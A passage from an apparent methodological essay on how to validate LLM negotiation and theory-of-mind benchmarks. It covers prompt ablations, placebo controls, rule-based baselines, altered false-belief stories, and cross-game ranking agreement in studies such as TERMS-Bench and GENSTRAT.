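The preferences step helped GPT-4o mini more when the prompt contained more of the other three steps, a pattern not visible in the averages. It raised success by 55 points with all three, by an average of 20 points with two, and by an average of about 2 points with one. With none, it lowered success by 40 points. Qwen's results show this pattern faintly, if at all, with no change in the first row and a 15-point loss in the last.

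The drop from 60 to 5 percent is too large for chance, even allowing for the number of comparisons in the table. GPT-3.5 fell from 20 percent to 0 in the same comparison. One possible reason is that the other steps draw attention to the model's own interests. In Carrasco Pollo and colleagues' wording, the model has to calculate its score for every past deal and then list three candidates "while keeping in mind your objectives". A weaker model that gets these instructions and none about balance might push for the deals it prefers. Without the preferences step, GPT-4o mini proposed a passing deal at some point in only 10 percent of games, compared with 100 percent with it.

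If this explanation is right, the instruction mainly corrects a bias that the rest of the prompt created. The explanation wouldn't account for why the step seemed to hurt when used alone. Anyone who looks for patterns after seeing 16 results will usually find some, so a new experiment would have to confirm the explanation. The overall average also depends heavily on the two extreme rows. Without the first row, the gain for GPT-4o mini would be less than 4 points, and without the last it would be 17.

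Removing all four steps gave 65 percent for GPT-4o mini, its best result, and 95 percent for Qwen, which tied for its best. The steps therefore weren't necessary for a high score in these runs. But the results don't show that the steps are harmful, because the differences between prompts could be due to chance. If GPT-4o mini had the same true success rate of 47.5 percent on all 16 prompts, its best score would still be about 67 percent. Qwen's 16 results vary no more than 20-game samples from a single success rate would.

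García and colleagues concluded the opposite, calling the steps as a whole essential. Their GPT-4o mini passed in 3 of 10 games without any steps and in 36 of 50 with the other five prompts. In the other re-run, the same model passed in 13 of 20 games without steps. Chance could explain the difference between the two no-steps results. So could the wording, because García and colleagues' shortest prompt still gives the model a scratchpad and asks it to explain its proposal.

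### Removing an instruction leaves the ability in place

Removing the instruction to consider others' preferences had no effect on Qwen's results, but considering them may still be useful. Qwen may infer the others' preferences on every turn without being told to, which would make the instruction redundant. The instruction would also have no effect on a model that couldn't infer preferences at all, or on one that found good compromises in some other way.

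A drop in success after removing the instruction is also hard to interpret, because the ablation doesn't separate the instruction's possible effects. The instruction might improve the model's guesses about what the others want, make it more willing to compromise, or just make it write more before answering.

Researchers could count how often a model's scratchpad mentions another party's preferences with and without the instruction, and check those statements against the score sheets. If Qwen discusses the other parties equally often and equally accurately in both versions, the ablation did not change what it was meant to change. If the instruction makes GPT-4o mini's statements more accurate, and games with more accurate statements succeed more often, the case for inference becomes much stronger.

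Scratchpads aren't a complete record of how a model reaches its answer, so this check could miss some inferences. It would still be more informative than the success rate alone.

### A placebo for prompts

Adding an instruction usually makes the model write more, and the extra text might help regardless of its subject. Testing the instruction therefore requires a control, just as drug trials use a placebo because some patients improve just from taking a pill.

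*Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) used such a control with three small open models on mathematics and science questions. One prompt asked for a direct answer, and another told the model to think step by step. The third, called "babble", told it to write at length in a stream of consciousness unrelated to the problem. Each model answered 200 questions from each of three benchmarks under every prompt. Thinking step by step raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 47.3 percent, although it lowered accuracy on the science questions for all three models. Babble also produced long outputs but didn't reliably have the same effects, so length alone is unlikely to explain them.

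Vera calls babble a partial control, because irrelevant rambling differs from reasoning in structure as well as subject. Babble could also distract a model or make its final answer harder to parse, and the program counts unreadable answers as wrong. If babble lowers scores, the real instruction looks better than it is. Vera suggests stronger controls, such as structured reasoning of the same length or a fixed token budget for every prompt. Fan's prose version of his JSON instructions, described earlier, was a stronger control of this kind.

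In the negotiation game, the placebo could be a step of the same length that asks the model to think about how the new buildings might look. Another version could ask it to restate its own priorities, which is relevant to the deal but doesn't involve considering the others' preferences. The researchers would also need to run the game without any extra step to see whether the placebo itself lowers the success rate. Suppose the model succeeded in 80 percent of games with the preferences step, 70 percent with no extra step and 79 percent with the step about buildings. Nearly all of the benefit would come from writing more. If the step about buildings also gave 70 percent, the benefit would come from the content of the preferences step.

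### Prompts chosen for one model

Abdelnabi and colleagues picked the prompt that worked best for GPT-4 and used it for the open models and Gemini Pro. Those models may have done worse partly because the prompt didn't suit them. García and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their results, and say that scores may reflect how a model responds to particular wording instead of how well it negotiates.

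The choice of prompt affects even the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's 81 percent and GPT-3.5's 20 percent come from different prompts, each the best for that model. When both models were given the prompt with all four steps, GPT-3.5 succeeded in 20 percent of games and GPT-4 in 15 percent. Comparing each model at its best seems fairer, since both were tested with six prompts. But a researcher who had tried only the full prompt would have found no advantage for GPT-4.

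Carrasco Pollo and colleagues warn that one prompt could favor one model while a different prompt favors its rival. In their own comparison, Qwen beat GPT-4o mini with all 16 prompts, but its lead varied from 20 to 85 points, so a single prompt would give a poor estimate of the gap between them.

A fair comparison would test the same number of prompts on every model in one set of games, then measure each model with its best prompt in new games. New games are needed because luck probably raised the best prompt's score in the first set. GPT-4o mini's 65 percent, for instance, would likely be lower in a second set.

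### When a simple rule does as well

Rule-based players offer a different control, because they can't respond to instructions or infer anything from a party's name. This table compares GPT-4's success rate with the share of passing deals from the two versions of the program described earlier:

| Game | Original rule (%) | Re-run rule (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base game | 37 | 63 | 81 |
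| New game 1 | 46 | 79 | 65 |
| New game 2 | 62 | 68 | 70 |
| New game 3 | 79 | 83 | 86 |

Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude from the original figures that capable models outperform the rule. But GPT-4 clearly leads the re-run's version of the rule only in the base game. The rule also satisfied all six parties at least as often as GPT-4 in every game, and in the first new game it did so 70 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for GPT-4.

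The two rules are meant to differ only in the order of the issues, which the re-run randomized. This probably matters most for the company, which moves last. If the company is below its minimum, the original rule makes it start with its top priority, the full grant, and hardly any deals with the full grant pass. With a random order, it often reaches its minimum through a less damaging change. Because such a small choice makes a 26-point difference, researchers should test several simple rules and compare models with the best of them.

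When a rule matches a model's score, the model may still be reasoning about the others, but the score is not evidence that it is. GPT-4o mini averaged 52.5 percent with the preferences step and 42.5 percent without it, both below the re-run rule's 63 percent. Even if the ten-point gain were statistically certain, a program could match the model's score without inferring anyone's preferences. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues say the harder problem is measuring what such a program lacks, including bargaining, deception and withholding information.

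This program uses all six secret score sheets, so a fairer comparison would be a rule that uses only the information available to the company. On each issue, the rule could take the option that the other parties named most often, then make the smallest changes that bring the company up to its minimum. It would use what the others say without inferring why they say it. A model that beat this rule would have to be doing something more with the conversation.

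Simple rule-based programs could also play the other five parties. In the existing ablations, all six parties follow the same prompt, so removing the preferences step changes everyone's messages. If success falls, the company may have stopped considering the others' preferences, or the others may have become less helpful to it. If the five programs stated their preferences in fixed sentences, only the company's prompt would change. Each game would also need about 6 model calls instead of 26, making it much more affordable to run several hundred games per prompt.

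## Do models change their play when the other party's interests change?

Changing what the other party wants, while keeping the prompt, tags and rules the same, is a more direct test than rewriting the prompt. Suppose the fishing cooperative in the ferry game wants day sailings in one version, and in another wants night sailings too because its catch has to reach the morning market. The company's model gets the same instructions in both versions and can learn about the difference only from the cooperative's messages.

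Let $D$ be the share of the company's offers that include night sailings when the cooperative wants them, minus the share when it doesn't. If the parser can read the same share $v$ of offers in both versions and counts the rest as having no night sailings, the recorded difference is $vD$, so poor formatting can only shrink it. A model whose offers don't depend on what the cooperative wants has a $D$ of zero, however well it formats them. The prompt's wording also has to stay fixed, because rewording alone changed how often GPT-4o mini bluffed in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's game.

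### A counterpart with known interests

TERMS-Bench is a benchmark in which a model bargains over price with a program (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*). The model plays buyer or seller and has a limit price. In each game, the program draws its own limit price, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The model has to infer all three from the program's prices and messages.

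Fixed rules turn these hidden traits into behavior. The program never accepts an offer beyond its limit. It accepts any other offer with probability

$$a = \sigma\left(\alpha \Delta + \beta \kappa - \gamma\left(1 - \sqrt{k/K}\right) + h\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is how far the offer beats the program's limit, $\kappa$ is its urgency and $k/K$ is the share of rounds already used. The term $h$ depends on its stance and on how the model has conceded so far, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability.

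To make a counteroffer, the program moves its last price part of the way toward its limit. A seller with a limit of $60 that closes a quarter of the remaining distance each time would ask for $100, then $90, then $82.50. A buyer who noticed that each step was three-quarters of the one before could work out the limit. The benchmark makes this harder because the rate varies with the hidden traits and the model's concessions, and the program adds random noise.

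After the program chooses its move, GPT-5.2 puts it into words, but the wording doesn't affect the program's decisions. Some versions of the counterpart hint at their stance in these messages. The versions also differ in how strongly they react to the model's recent offers. Two more versions add random behavior or hardball tactics.

Each of 13 models played the same 1,800 games, and in a third of the games no price could suit both sides. In the table, gain is the share of the distance between the two sides' limits that the model won, averaged over games where a deal was possible. Belief error combines the model's mistakes about the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance, so lower is better.

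| Player | Gain (%) | Deals when possible (%) | Belief error | Games with critical violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 99.3 | 0.222 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6 | 95.1 | 0.218 | 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0 | 98.2 | 0.229 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0 | 99.8 | 0.260 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9 | 99.7 | 0.271 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.8 | 97.5 | 0.228 | 0.61 |
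| GPT-5.5 | 60.6 | 99.2 | 0.228 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.4 | 98.2 | 0.237 | 2.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.1 | 99.1 | 0.212 | 1.50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.7 | 97.1 | 0.236 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1 | 99.4 | 0.242 | 0.00 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 52.2 | 99.9 | 0.247 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.9 | 52.2 | 0.251 | 0.00 |
| Fixed rule, 30% | 38.7 | 99.9 | – | 0.00 |
| Fixed rule, 10% | 29.0 | 94.5 | – | 0.00 |
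| Fixed rule, 1% | 27.3 | 92.2 | – | 0.00 |

Doubao had the highest deal rate but won a smaller share than 11 of the other models. The benchmark separates failing to close a deal from closing a poor one, because it calculates gain as the deal rate times the average gain per deal. It also counts agreements in games where the model should have walked away. Qwen made one such agreement in 600 games, and the other models made none.

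GPT-4o mini had no critical violations, a category that includes invalid actions, yet it did worse than all three fixed rules. These rules ignore the counterpart's interests and concede a set share of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer. The other 12 models clearly beat them. But the rules did better the faster they conceded. The fastest one in the table concedes 30 percent, so a faster rule might narrow the gap.

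### What models do with the information

Accurate beliefs about the counterpart didn't reliably lead to better deals. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but came ninth in gains. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate beliefs but gained more than three times as much as GPT-4o mini. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between belief accuracy and gains is about 0.36, which could easily be chance with so few models. No frontier model's beliefs became more accurate overall during ten rounds of bargaining.

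To find out why models fall short, Zhang and colleagues gave some of them extra information. In one condition, the model received the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the counterpart's traits. In another, it received the true traits. They compared the results with a reference strategy calculated from the program's rules:

$$U_{\text{ref}} - U_{\text{base}} = (U_{\text{prob}} - U_{\text{base}}) + (U_{\text{true}} - U_{\text{prob}}) + (U_{\text{ref}} - U_{\text{true}})$$

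Here $U$ is the average payoff in each condition. The table gives each part as a percentage of the total gap.

| Model | Closed by exact probabilities | Closed by the true traits | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 53 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 130 | −31 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18 | 82 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | −6 | 8 | 98 |

The negative number for Opus 4.7 means that it beat the reference strategy, which is only approximate, when it knew the true traits.

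The stronger models can therefore adapt their play to the other side's interests when they know exactly what those are. GPT-4o mini hardly benefited from the same information. This is good evidence that the models differ in bargaining ability, because the output format was the same and both models could follow it. But using a known limit price is much easier than discovering one in conversation. Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from exact probabilities, so it seems to have trouble acting on uncertain information.

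The counterpart's messages do affect the models, but not in a useful way. All 13 models won less, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, when the messages contained real hints about the counterpart's stance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that warm messages lead models to concede too much and that pressure makes them behave erratically. When the researchers based the games on real Amazon products, the loss from hints shrank for all 11 models they retested, perhaps because the product's usual price gave the models a firmer reference point.

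Ten of the 13 models also won slightly less from counterparts that acted mainly on their hidden traits than from those that reacted more to recent offers. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a failure of inference, though the first group may simply be harder to bargain with. Their comparison of bargaining styles is more revealing. Some models held close to their opening price and others quickly accepted offers, but none changed style when facing a different kind of counterpart.

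### Predicting a move and responding to it

A model may correctly predict what another player will do and still fail to act on that prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another player's behavior, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it. They argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks test only prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the difference as a gap between knowing and doing.

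Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player that knows the opponent always plays rock can earn 1 point per round by playing paper. They measure adaptation by regret, which is how many fewer points a player earns than it would with this best response. A player that chooses at random has a regret of about 1 per round.

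| Player | Correct predictions (%) | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4 | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8 | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 63.7 | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama 2 predicted almost all of its opponent's moves but still played about as badly as random play would. Choosing each move a third of the time is the Nash equilibrium, so a benchmark that rewarded closeness to equilibrium would have given Llama 2 a high score for ignoring its opponent.

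Unreadable answers can't explain this result. For the Llama 2 and Mixtral rows, the researchers drew each move directly from the model's probabilities for the allowed words. In later tests, they let the model try again until its answer fit the format.

The high prediction score is weak evidence that the model understood its opponent, though. After a long list of rounds in which the opponent played "Rock", a language model can predict the next word by continuing the pattern, without any notion of an opponent. When the researchers instead asked Mixtral what the opponent would play next, its accuracy fell from 96.7 to 59.6 percent. The gap between its actual regret and the regret implied by its predictions also fell, from 0.49 to 0.28. Some of the apparent failure to act on knowledge may therefore come from overestimating what the model knew.

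Llama 3 70B still chose poorly when it didn't have to predict the opponent's move. It had a regret of 0.238 when the prompt told it the opponent's actual next move. The learning program did better, with a regret of 0.083, even though it had to discover both the payoffs and the opponent's habit.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill had the opposite pattern, playing better than its predictions would suggest, but it did well only against the fixed opponent. Its regret rose to 0.906 against a tit-for-tat opponent, which reacted to the model's own moves. Against this kind of opponent, it did very well in a coordination game and badly in the prisoner's dilemma. These are all older open models, so the results are weak evidence about current frontier models, but they show that prediction and adaptation need separate tests.

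### Familiar stories with one detail changed

Researchers used the same approach on written theory-of-mind tests before applying it to games. In a standard false-belief story, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". When asked what Sam believes is inside, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99 percent. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed details that should have changed the answer. He made similar changes to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is away.

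| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95 |
| Sam can't read | 98 |
| A friend Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94 |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97 |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97 |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99 |

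Ullman compares this to a machine that answers a hundred easy multiplication questions but fails on 213 × 261. The failure suggests that the machine never learned a general method, so averaging the failure with the successes would be misleading. Formatting also affected his results. With a transparent bag and a different question, GPT-3.5 favored the right answer, but adding a space to the prompt made it favor the wrong one.

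Newer models handle most of these changes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses two newly written stories for each of seven changes, since models may have seen the originals in training. On the ten stories that didn't depend on seeing the moved object, Claude scored 10 out of 10 with its reasoning mode on and 7 with it off. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini scored 9, and GPT-5 scored 8.5. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding the right answer but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind.

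In the other four stories, the object is in plain view when its owner returns. GPT-5 earned half marks on two of them, and no other model earned any credit. On one of the four, Claude called the situation a "classic false belief task" and said that the owner would look where he had left the flower.

de Haan and colleagues think the models failed because they couldn't picture the scene. Claude's comment also fits the explanation that it recognized a familiar story and gave the familiar answer. Adding a sentence to say that the owner sees the flower as he walks in would help to decide, because it removes the need to picture anything. It would also remove an ambiguity, since a person might head for the old spot before noticing that the flower had moved.

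Other tests have found similar shortcuts. In *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), a model did very well when a story had new characters, objects and places, but when the researchers added another person, it often reported the beliefs of the usual main character instead. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) reports that o3-mini made one location error far more often than GPT-4 or DeepSeek-R1, although it was trained specifically to reason. On *CoMMET* (2026), a benchmark for models that also process images, models scored almost perfectly on simple tasks but much worse on harder questions, especially "why" questions.

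A negotiation game with predictable parties resembles the original stories. GPT-4 could guess many preferences in the six-party game before anyone spoke, so its success there doesn't show how it would play if a party wanted something unusual.

### Opening prices and the size of the bargain

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested six models in three bargaining games. In one game, a seller with a secret cost and a buyer with a secret maximum haggle over a price, and the seller makes the first offer. Costs ranged from 20 to 40 and maximums from 60 to 80, but the opening prices of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro clustered at round numbers, especially 50. The seller can't know the buyer's maximum when it makes the first offer, so the clustering is better evidence that these models respond weakly to their own costs than that they fail to adapt to the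 buyer.

Final prices stayed close to opening prices, with rank correlations of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Ríos and colleagues take this as evidence of anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first number mentioned. However, they rescaled both prices using the same cost and maximum, which can create a correlation by itself. Even if every seller opened at 50 and every deal closed at 48, the rescaled prices would rise and fall together as the cost and maximum varied. Assigning opening prices at random would be a better test.

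Another experiment comes closer to changing the other party's interests. The researchers widened the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's maximum from 10 to 90 and had each model play both sides. The seller got the larger share when the gap was small, but the buyer did better once it passed about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini.

A seller that always settled for 25 more than its cost would produce Claude's turning point, because each side would get 25 at a gap of 50 and the buyer would keep everything beyond that. So the sellers may have responded too little to what buyers could afford. But the same model also played the buyer, and a buyer that hid its maximum well would have the same effect. The experiment therefore can't show how well any model adapted to an opponent, though it does show that models bargain differently from each other.

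### Scoring the reasoning separately from the move

A game's outcome often doesn't show where a model went wrong. *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) therefore has models answer two or three questions before each move, and a program checks the answers. In Connect Four, for example, the model has to say whether its opponent has a winning move.

One of their negotiation transcripts shows why this is useful. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to divide two units of one item, two of a second and five of a third. A unit of each was worth 9, 1 and 2 points to GPT-4o mini, and 10, 5 and 0 points to Claude. Claude offered GPT-4o mini one unit of the first item, one of the second and two of the third. GPT-4o mini valued this at 23 points and accepted because that was well above 15, half of the points available to it. The offer was actually worth 9 + 1 + 4 = 14 points. Asking the model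 what the offer is worth exposes this mistake, which is hard to see from the outcome because the split looks like a sensible compromise.

Both negotiation questions ask only what a proposal is worth to the model itself, so the answers can't show whether it understands the other side's interests. The third item was worth nothing to Claude, and the second was worth little to GPT-4o mini. If they had split the first item evenly, with Claude taking all of the second and GPT-4o mini all of the third, GPT-4o mini would have had 19 points and Claude 20, instead of 14 and 15. The program stores both players' values, so it could also prompt each model to say which items the other player values.

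For these questions, the model also has to follow a new formatting rule, putting each answer after the label "Intermediate Thinking Result" in square brackets. In a later test on Connect Four, DeepSeek-R1 beat Gemini 2.0 Pro by 7 games to 3 and tied with o1-preview, but it scored 0.176 out of 1 on the questions, compared with 0.396 for Gemini and 0.854 for o1-preview. Lin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often didn't give its intermediate answers in the required format, so its low score combines wrong answers with missing ones. TERMS-Bench similarly requires models to report their beliefs as well as their offers.

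The questions can also change how a model plays. GPT-4o used Lin and colleagues' prompt, which includes the questions and advice on strategy, to play tic-tac-toe against a copy of itself with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. It won 14 games and lost 5. A benchmark that asks what the other party wants may lead a model to consider something it would otherwise have ignored. Asking after the move, in a separate copy of the conversation, would avoid this.

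### Parties that don't want what their names suggest

Neutral item names are one way to keep a model from guessing what each player wants. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, two players divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. One values A twice as much as B, and the other has the opposite preference. Their combined value is highest if each takes all of the item it prefers, while an even split produces 75 percent of that maximum. In free conversation, the agreements of two small Llama models averaged 75.3 and 76.1 percent, barely better than an even split. With a structured protocol, the larger model averaged about 83 percent, which is what the players would get if each took two-thirds of the item it preferred.

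Neutral names remove the stereotype, but a stronger test would make it misleading. Most people would expect a fishing cooperative to object to night ferries, so the cooperative in the ferry game could want them in half of the games and object to them in the rest. A script should generate the cooperative's messages so that nothing else changes. The messages should give a reason, such as the morning market, without naming an option, so that the company can't succeed by copying words. In some games, the cooperative should say nothing about its wishes.

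The different readings predict different results. The table shows how often the company would offer the sailing times that the cooperative really wants.

| How the company's model plays | Expected wish, unstated | Expected wish, stated | Unexpected wish, unstated | Unexpected wish, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listens, and otherwise guesses from the name | Usually | Usually | Rarely | Usually |
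| Guesses from the name only | Usually | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |
| Formats perfectly but chooses at random | Half the time | Half the time | Half the time | Half the time |

The last column separates models that respond to what the cooperative says it wants from models that guess. A company that offered day sailings to everyone would get the same results as one that guessed from the cooperative's name, so the researchers should also run games in which the cooperative is just "Party B". If a model offered night sailings in 60 percent of games when the cooperative wanted them and 40 percent when it didn't, about 95 games per version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

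The six-party game needs a different change. The researchers would have to reverse what one party wants on an issue and adjust the other scores to keep the number of passing deals the same. They could then check whether the company's offers on that issue changed, as well as whether the final deal passed. Exchanging the score sheets and minimums of the Green Alliance and the workers' union, so that the union cares most about the environment, would not be enough. Neither party has a veto, so the same 55 deals would pass, and a model that ignored the exchange would do just as well.

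## Do scores agree across games and with other measures?

If a negotiation score reflects reasoning about other parties, models that do well in one game should also do well in other games that require this reasoning. Their rankings should agree less with rankings on tests of other abilities, such as arithmetic. Psychologists call the first pattern convergent evidence and the second discriminant evidence. Most benchmark designers don't look for either. In Bean and colleagues' review, only 35.2 percent of articles compared the new benchmark with others for similar abilities.

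### Crossing abilities with formats

Two tests can agree because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. To separate these causes, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring each of several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describes this as a practical procedure for applying Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, which had lacked one.

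Suppose researchers test many models on reasoning about others and on arithmetic, with each test in both prose and JSON. These are invented correlations between the four sets of scores:

| | Reasoning, prose | Arithmetic, prose | Reasoning, JSON | Arithmetic, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, prose | (0.81) | | | |
| Arithmetic, prose | 0.32 | (0.81) | | |
| Reasoning, JSON | 0.54 | 0.22 | (0.85) | |
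| Arithmetic, JSON | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.63 | (0.85) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which show how well each test agrees with a repeat of itself.

Reasoning and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.63 when both tests use JSON but at only 0.32 when both use prose, which shows the effect of format. The JSON correlation is higher than the correlation between two tests of the same ability in different formats (0.54). A researcher who used only JSON would wrongly conclude that the two abilities are closely related.

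In this example, the ability being tested explains 81 percent of the variance in prose scores. It explains 36 percent of the variance in JSON scores, and formatting skill explains another 49 percent. The two abilities correlate at 0.4, so their JSON tests correlate at 0.36 × 0.4 + 0.49 = 0.63. If JSON scores depended on ability as much as prose scores do, and not on formatting, tests of the same ability would correlate at 0.81 and tests of different abilities at 0.32.

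The example assumes that formatting skill is unrelated to the two abilities, but larger models tend to be better at all three, which raises every correlation in the table and makes the format effect harder to see. The method would also need nearly a hundred models to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.63 from one of 0.32, while most game studies test about ten. With few models, a scoring fault alone can produce a correlation, as in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's withdrawn finding about bluffing and clue-giving.

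*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the approach to 56 existing benchmarks by comparing how they rank models. One question, taken from Campbell and Fiske, is whether tests of different concepts agree more than expected when they share a method. This is hard to answer with existing benchmarks because each usually comes in a single format.

### One negotiation game in five versions

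Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran three models on all five versions of the six-party game and compared the results with the original ones for GPT-4. The rewritten version has the same score sheets as the base game but different names and descriptions. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a passing deal.

| Version | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5 72B | Mistral-Small | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
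| Base game | 81 | 85 | 80 | 55 |
| Base game, rewritten | 86 | 95 | 60 | 55 |
| New game 1 | 65 | 80 | 25 | 35 |
| New game 2 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 15 |
| New game 3 | 86 | 80 | 0 | 55 |

Mistral-Small did about as well as GPT-4 in the base game but failed all 20 times in new game 3. Chance can't explain this drop, since the 95 percent intervals for Mistral-Small are roughly 56 to 94 percent in the base game and 0 to 17 percent in game 3. GPT-4 and the rule-based program both did very well in game 3, so it wasn't hard in general.

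Carrasco Pollo and colleagues don't say whether Mistral-Small's final deals were unreadable or just bad. Formatting seems the less likely cause. The tags were the same in every version, and they chose Mistral-Small as one of three models for confirming that their new code worked because it kept to the format. Playing the company, it proposed a passing deal at some point in half of its runs of game 3, so it seems to have found acceptable deals and then moved away from them.

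They conclude that the benchmark doesn't support an objective comparison of negotiation skill. This is more troubling because the five versions are so similar. All are about construction projects, and between 55 and 57 of the 720 deals pass in each. If rankings change this much between near-copies of one game, a ranking from a single version is weak evidence of negotiation skill in general.

### Games that no model has seen

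*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) found a much more stable order. It uses a program that generates two-player card games with betting, so models can't have memorized the games in training. For each game, the program randomly picks a deck, hand sizes and a sequence of phases, such as betting rounds, auctions and chances to peek at a card. It then joins the text for each part into a rulebook. In one game, each player holds three of eight cards and can look at an opponent's card, with a 50 percent chance of having to pay a chip. At the end, a pair of jacks adds 3 points to a hand and every king subtracts 3.

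The program rejects games that last too long, clearly favor one seat or contain branches that play never reaches. It accepted 2,000 of 12,351 draws, and the researchers chose 50 that were as different from each other as possible. Twelve models then played 40,412 matches. Two models play each deal twice and swap seats, so neither benefits from better cards. The researchers estimate each model's strength $\alpha$ from

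$$y = \alpha_i - \alpha_j + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the chips that model $i$ gains minus the chips that model $j$ gains, and $\varepsilon$ is random error.

To test whether the leaderboard's order holds in other games, they built six games outside this generator and had ten models play 60 or 72 matches of each. They compared the results with the leaderboard using rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation. The correlation was 0.88, 0.84 and 0.66 for three card games, 0.79 for a board game, 0.78 for a market and 0.82 for a contract negotiation over four issues. Averaging each model's results across all six games gave a correlation of 0.95.

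Averaging can produce a jump like this if each game measures one shared ability plus noise of its own. A game that correlates at 0.8 with the ability shares 0.64 of its variance with it, and the other 0.36 is noise. Averaging six such games cuts the noise variance to 0.06, so the average correlates at √(0.64 / 0.70) = 0.96 with the ability. This is a good argument for using many games. A leaderboard based on 12 of the 50 games, picked at random, usually correlated at about 0.94 with the full leaderboard.

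Much of the agreement comes from the gap between strong and weak models. The table shows the strength of each model that played the six new games and its score on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes.

| Model | Strength in the 50 games | Strength in the negotiation | LMArena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +0.35 | 1474 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.28 | 1475 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | 0.00 | 1497 |
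| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.02 | 1487 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +0.04 | 1502 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.08 | 1452 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | +0.04 | 1417 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.03 | 1433 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.34 | 1441 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −0.28 | 1318 |

Among the top five models, the rank correlation between the leaderboard and a single new game ranges from −0.4 (the board game) to 0.7. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game but between sixth and eighth in the card games. A single game is therefore little help in choosing between two leading models, though it easily distinguishes both from Llama.

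So the two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Carrasco Pollo and colleagues' table, the average rank correlation between the four versions with different score sheets is 0.5. This is lower than in GENSTRAT, but the estimate is very imprecise because it rests on four models. Each of their results also comes from 20 games scored as pass or fail, while chip counts measure how much a model won or lost. Mistral-Small's collapse still shows that a model can have a serious weakness in one game that an average over many games would hide.

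### Is it just general ability?

Models that are good at everything would keep a similar order in any set of games. LMArena's ranking correlates with the GENSTRAT leaderboard at 0.75 and with the six new games at 0.72. A partial correlation estimates how well two measures agree once a third is held fixed:

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz} r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

With $x$ as the leaderboard, $y$ as the new games and $z$ as LMArena, the partial correlation is (0.95 − 0.75 × 0.72) / 0.46, or about 0.89. Shadarevian and colleagues report 0.90, with a 95 percent interval from 0.34 to 1.00. The leaderboard therefore seems to reflect something that LMArena does not measure. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest LMArena score but the fifth-highest strength in the table.

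General ability could still be the explanation. LMArena measures which answers people like, and a model could be better at long, careful reasoning of every kind without getting more votes. A stronger test would also control for the models' scores on hard mathematics and on following long instructions.

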